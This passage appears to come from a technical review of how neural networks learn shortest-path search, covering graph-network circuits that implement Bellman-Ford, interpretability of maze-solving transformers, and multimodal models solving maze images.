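A network can also perform perfectly on a test while using a procedure that would fail elsewhere. He et al. trained a two-layer graph network to output, for each node, both the distance after two rounds of Bellman-Ford and whether breadth-first search reaches the node in two steps. Each node received a distance label, 0 at the source and 1000 elsewhere, and a flag, 1 at the source and 0 elsewhere.

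A breadth-first search would pass the flag from neighbor to neighbor and ignore edge lengths. The network's reachability accuracy was 1.00 on 300 test graphs, which ranged from three-node cycles to graphs of 200 nodes. This score might suggest that the network had learned to pass the flag along.

To find the connections that mattered most, He and colleagues compared each ordinary graph with a corrupted version, in which every edge had length 0 and the source and non-source inputs were swapped. They scored each connection by estimating how much the output would change if the connection carried its value from the corrupted version. They then built a circuit from complete input-to-output paths through the highest-scoring connections. The circuit had 11 of the network's 18,432 connections.

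| Part of the network | Distance error | Reachability accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Whole network | 0.0519 | 1.00 |
| Circuit alone | 0.0499 | 0.9831 |
| Everything except the circuit | 58,038 | 0.8198 |

The last accuracy is what the network would get by calling every node reachable. The circuit is therefore necessary for both tasks and almost sufficient. A network trained on distances alone gave similar results. The full network's error was 0.0578, compared with 0.0545 with only its 10-connection circuit and about 21,871 without the circuit.

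The two-task circuit is almost the same as the one for distances alone. The network does not pass the flag along but calculates a reachability score from its internal distance, h:

score = −0.2927 × h + 2.6463.

A positive score means "reachable". Nodes the search has not reached still have a very large distance, so they score far below zero. In four more training runs, He and colleagues found circuits that did the same thing with different neurons.

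The formula also implies an edit that should make the network fail. The score changes sign when h = 2.6463 / 0.2927, which is about 9.04 in the network's own units. A node that is only two steps away should therefore read as unreachable if the edges leading to it are long enough. Take a path s–a–b with s as the source, and suppose the network's units are the same as those of the edge lengths:

| Lengths of s–a and a–b | Distance to b | Score | Network's predicted answer | Breadth-first search |
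|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | 4 | 1.48 | Reachable | Reachable |
| 4 and 5 | 9 | 0.01 | Reachable | Reachable |
| 6 and 6 | 12 | −0.87 | Unreachable | Reachable |

This prediction comes from the formula, and He and colleagues do not report testing it. The network may scale distances differently, so an experimenter should first read h on a few graphs and compare it with the true distances. Connections outside the circuit, which must account for the difference between the circuit's accuracy of 0.9831 and the whole network's 1.00, might also move the point at which the answer changes.

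Ordinary tests could easily miss such an error. In the main group of training paths, only two edges have a nonzero length, and these lengths are at most 4 and 5, so no distance exceeds 9. That is just below the threshold if the units match. Many of the test graphs also had many edges. In a 200-node graph where each pair of nodes has a 50% chance of an edge, two nodes have about 50 two-step routes between them, and the shortest is likely to be short.

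An experimenter could also keep the edge lengths unchanged and give the two inputs different sources. Suppose the distance label marks s as the source and the flag marks a distant node t. A network that passed the flag along would classify the nodes near t as reachable, while one that relied on distance would classify the nodes near s as reachable. Ordinary examples can't separate these possibilities because the distance label and the flag marked the same source in training.

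The weights and the removal experiments are strong evidence against a separate breadth-first search. They distinguish less well between algorithms that compute the distances. In another experiment, He and colleagues trained one network on seven tasks, including two named after Dijkstra's algorithm and Bellman-Ford, and found that the circuits for these two overlapped heavily. In both tasks, the network receives a source and edge lengths and must output each node's predecessor on a shortest path, so the overlap could mean that it uses a single procedure for both. Its test accuracy was about 82 percent on each, so it did not carry out either algorithm exactly.

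### A network that learned to compare old and new labels

In the networks described so far, every node had an edge of length 0 to itself, so its old label was among the values from which the network took a minimum. This comparison with the old label separates Bellman-Ford from value iteration. It was built into the design, so training did not have to produce it.

He and colleagues had also trained a version without these self-loops. In that version, the minimum covered only a node's neighbors, and the network had to learn how to compare the result with the old label. Its circuit had 17 connections. Let n be the best offer from a neighbor and o the old label. The weights in the first layer approximate the formula

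min(n, o) = n − max(0, n − o).

The smaller of a node's old label o and its neighbor's offer n equals n minus the positive part of n − o. If n is 7 and o is 4, this formula gives 7 − 3 = 4, so the node keeps its old label. If n is 3 and o is still 4, it gives 3 − 0 = 3, so the node takes the neighbor's offer. One neuron computes the positive part of 0.5905n − 0.6102o, which is nearly proportional to the positive part of n − o. Later connections can rescale this value and subtract it from n. Because the two weights differ slightly, the switch happens when n is about 3 percent larger than o.

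This is the trained network mentioned earlier that learned a self-comparison although its training labels did not require one.

He and colleagues identified the comparison from the weights, and a simple test could confirm it. The network receives starting labels as inputs, so an experimenter can supply a false one without overwriting any activations. Suppose an edge of length 1 joins the source s to a node a, and a starts with the label 0.4 instead of 1000. Bellman-Ford keeps 0.4, while value iteration replaces it with 1. Based on the weights, the result should be close to 0.4 after the first layer. Most maze networks receive only walls, a start and a goal, so the experimenter would have to overwrite an internal state instead.

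### Training graphs that force Bellman-Ford

Researchers can also choose training graphs that rival algorithms cannot fit. Nerem, Chen and colleagues (2025) prove in *Graph neural networks extrapolate out-of-distribution for shortest paths* that a certain type of graph network must run Bellman-Ford if its training loss is low enough. This work is the basis for the training that He and colleagues used.

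The proof starts with a one-layer network with only five parameters. When its neurons are active, the network multiplies each neighbor's label by one number and the edge length by another, then adds the two products and a constant. It takes the minimum over the neighbors, then scales and shifts the result to get the node's new label. This is one round of Bellman-Ford if labels and lengths both have a total multiplier of 1 and the constants cancel. Many settings satisfy these conditions. For example, the network can double everything before the minimum and halve it afterward.

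Nerem and colleagues train this network on eight paths, each with one or two edges. A neuron of this type outputs zero when its input is negative, so on any input the network follows one of four linear rules. The eight paths are enough to identify the right rule and fix its multipliers. If every error on them is below ε/20, the error on any graph is at most ε times the correct label, plus ε. With ε = 0.1, errors below 0.005 on the eight paths would guarantee that every label on any graph is within 10 percent of the correct one, plus 0.1.

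Larger networks have many more ways to fit a few examples, so the main theorem adds a penalty for every nonzero parameter. A network with L layers, whose two internal functions each have m layers, needs mL + mK + K nonzero parameters to compute K rounds of Bellman-Ford. When L, K and m are all 2, this is 10, the size of the circuit that He and colleagues recovered.

The proof then uses different training graphs to rule out alternatives:

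- A single edge of length 1 forces the network to keep at least one nonzero parameter in each layer of the function that updates nodes.
- A graph designed for K rounds forces K layers to use both a label and an edge length. Together with the single edge, it raises the minimum to the number that Bellman-Ford needs.
- Paths with a first edge of length a and another edge of length b, with zeros elsewhere, force each round to give labels and lengths the right weight. Moving b along the path tests different rounds.

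A network with fewer parameters cannot fit these graphs, and one with more has a larger penalty. In the 10-parameter case, the relative error on any graph is below 5 percent under the conditions of the theorem.

Training by gradient descent cannot easily use a count of nonzero parameters, so the experiments penalized the total size of the weights instead. The penalized network had a test error of 0.006 on 200 graphs of up to 200 nodes. Without the penalty, the error was 0.288. Nerem and colleagues then fed each network's output back into it so that a network trained on two rounds performed six. The errors on graphs with an average of about five edges per node were:

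| Training and number of rounds | 100 nodes | 500 nodes | 1,000 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| With penalty, two rounds | 0.0036 | 0.0036 | 0.0035 |
| With penalty, six rounds | 0.0022 | 0.0029 | 0.0041 |
| Without penalty, two rounds | 0.0202 | 0.0242 | 0.0183 |
| Without penalty, six rounds | 0.0617 | 0.0881 | 0.0951 |

Size made little difference to either network, but with repetition the unpenalized network made about three to five times as many errors. A test with only two rounds would have made the two networks look more alike than they are.

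The training examples rule out breadth-first search because their edges have different lengths. The network's design rules out Dijkstra's algorithm and value iteration. Each node receives information only from its neighbors, so it cannot find the smallest label in the whole graph, as Dijkstra's algorithm requires. Each node also counts as its own neighbor, so the network compares new labels with old ones, which value iteration does not do.

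The theorem covers arbitrary starting labels, including false ones that no search would produce, so it also predicts how a network that meets its conditions will respond to a label that is too low. But it applies only to graph networks that take a minimum over neighbors and are trained on these particular graphs, not to networks that learn from pictures of mazes.

### Transformers trained on mazes

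Researchers know more about how transformers represent a maze than about how they search it. *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?* (2026) summarizes two studies from 2024. Nolte and others found that transformers trained on mazes store the connections between cells in a form that a linear map can extract, and that some attention heads, which move information between positions in the input, follow these connections. Spies and others reached similar conclusions with sparse autoencoders, which split activations into separate features. Any search algorithm uses information about which cells are connected, so these results don't rule any out.

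In *One Model, Two Roles*, Shen, Su and Kyrillidis (2026) examined a recurrent transformer that updates two sets of activations in turn. The default version solved an average of 71 percent of 30-by-30 mazes across five training runs. After every update, they translated both sets into mazes using the part of the network that normally produces the answer. One set always gave a complete proposed solution, even when it was wrong. The other left some cells undecided, and the locations of those cells changed from update to update.

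A breadth-first search would label cells in order of their distance from the start and then leave those labels unchanged, which does not look like the moving undecided cells. However, Shen and colleagues caution that these translations do not establish what either set of activations computes, since training gave direct feedback on only one set. They also froze one set at a time and found signs that each depends on the other, although the effects varied between tasks and training runs. Freezing a whole set does not separate search algorithms, because no algorithm implies a specific result for that test.

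The network fails on 29 percent of mazes, all of which a correct search algorithm would solve. Comparing its wrong answers with those of flawed or unfinished searches, as Knutson and colleagues did for DT-Net, might show what it does instead of a correct search.

The model in *Continuous Memory Machines* (2026) receives an image of a 39-by-39 maze and predicts a complete route at each of 50 internal steps. It solved 61.6 percent of new mazes on average, compared with 37.4 percent for its predecessor. Its attention moves along the path as it predicts the correct moves. This movement could be the search itself, or it could follow a route the model has already found.

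Two mazes that differ only in a distant wall could help show whether a model finds the route before its attention traces it. The wall determines whether the left or the right branch at the first junction reaches the goal. If attention reliably took the correct branch in both mazes without exploring the wrong branch, the model would have to have found the route first.

*From Memories to Maps* (2025) reports evidence that a transformer does not rely on planning a path in either open grids or tree mazes. The model chooses moves using a record of earlier experience in its input. The researchers looked for signs that it uses the places between its current position and the goal, and they also disabled the parts of the record that described those places.

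The result for tree mazes is stronger because an open grid has other routes that could hide the effect of disabling a place. It is evidence against a search that runs from the current position when the model chooses a move. The model could still have calculated useful values earlier, as it read the record, and stored them elsewhere.

*Library of Layers (LoL)* takes another approach, training a transformer to write traces of five search strategies. Only the router, which chooses the order of the layers, received a description of the strategy. An experimenter can use the cells written in a trace to check which strategy the output follows. But the network could still produce a breadth-first trace by another internal procedure, such as calculating the distances of many cells at once and then listing the cells in order.

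### Multimodal models that search in words

General-purpose models that accept images can also write out a search without being trained on a particular maze strategy for the test. In *From Pixels to BFS*, Rodríguez Salgado (2026) gave 110 maze images to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba in March and April 2026. The models had to return a shortest path or report that none existed. GPT-5.5 solved 96 of the 100 main mazes with a medium amount of reasoning and 15 without reasoning.

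Rodríguez Salgado describes the common strategy as converting the image into a text grid and then searching it breadth-first in words. In the quoted trace from Claude Opus 4.6, however, the model follows one path until it meets a wall, tries another, and compares complete routes of 11 and 15 moves. This looks more like repeated depth-first attempts than breadth-first search, which does not need to compare complete routes because the first one it finds is the shortest.

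The evidence for the other companies' models is less direct, since their reasoning was not visible in the same way. Rodríguez Salgado infers a step-by-step search from the many tokens they used, their improvement with more reasoning, and their failures on long paths. These observations suggest that the models work through the maze serially, but many search algorithms do that.

Claude Opus 4.7 solved 31 mazes from images but 90 in a control that gave it the correct grid as text, with the same reasoning setting. Many of its failures on images therefore had nothing to do with search, so its errors there are weak evidence about how it looks for a path.

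The scoring can also reject a valid path, because the benchmark accepts only the shortest paths it lists, at most 50 per maze. GPT-5.5 solved four of ten harder 20-by-20 mazes. On three others, it reported the correct length of the shortest path, but its path, which may have been valid, was not on the list.

Token counts could be a better test if the mazes were chosen for it. A diagonal chain of ten open two-by-two blocks, each sharing a corner cell with the next, has only 31 cells but 2^10 = 1,024 shortest paths from one end to the other. A model that wrote out every path would need far more tokens than one that visited each cell once. If a model's token use grew only in proportion to the number of blocks, it could not be listing every path, but could be running a depth-first search that remembers which cells it has visited. To tell that search from breadth-first search, the experimenter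 would still need to see the order in which the model visits the cells.
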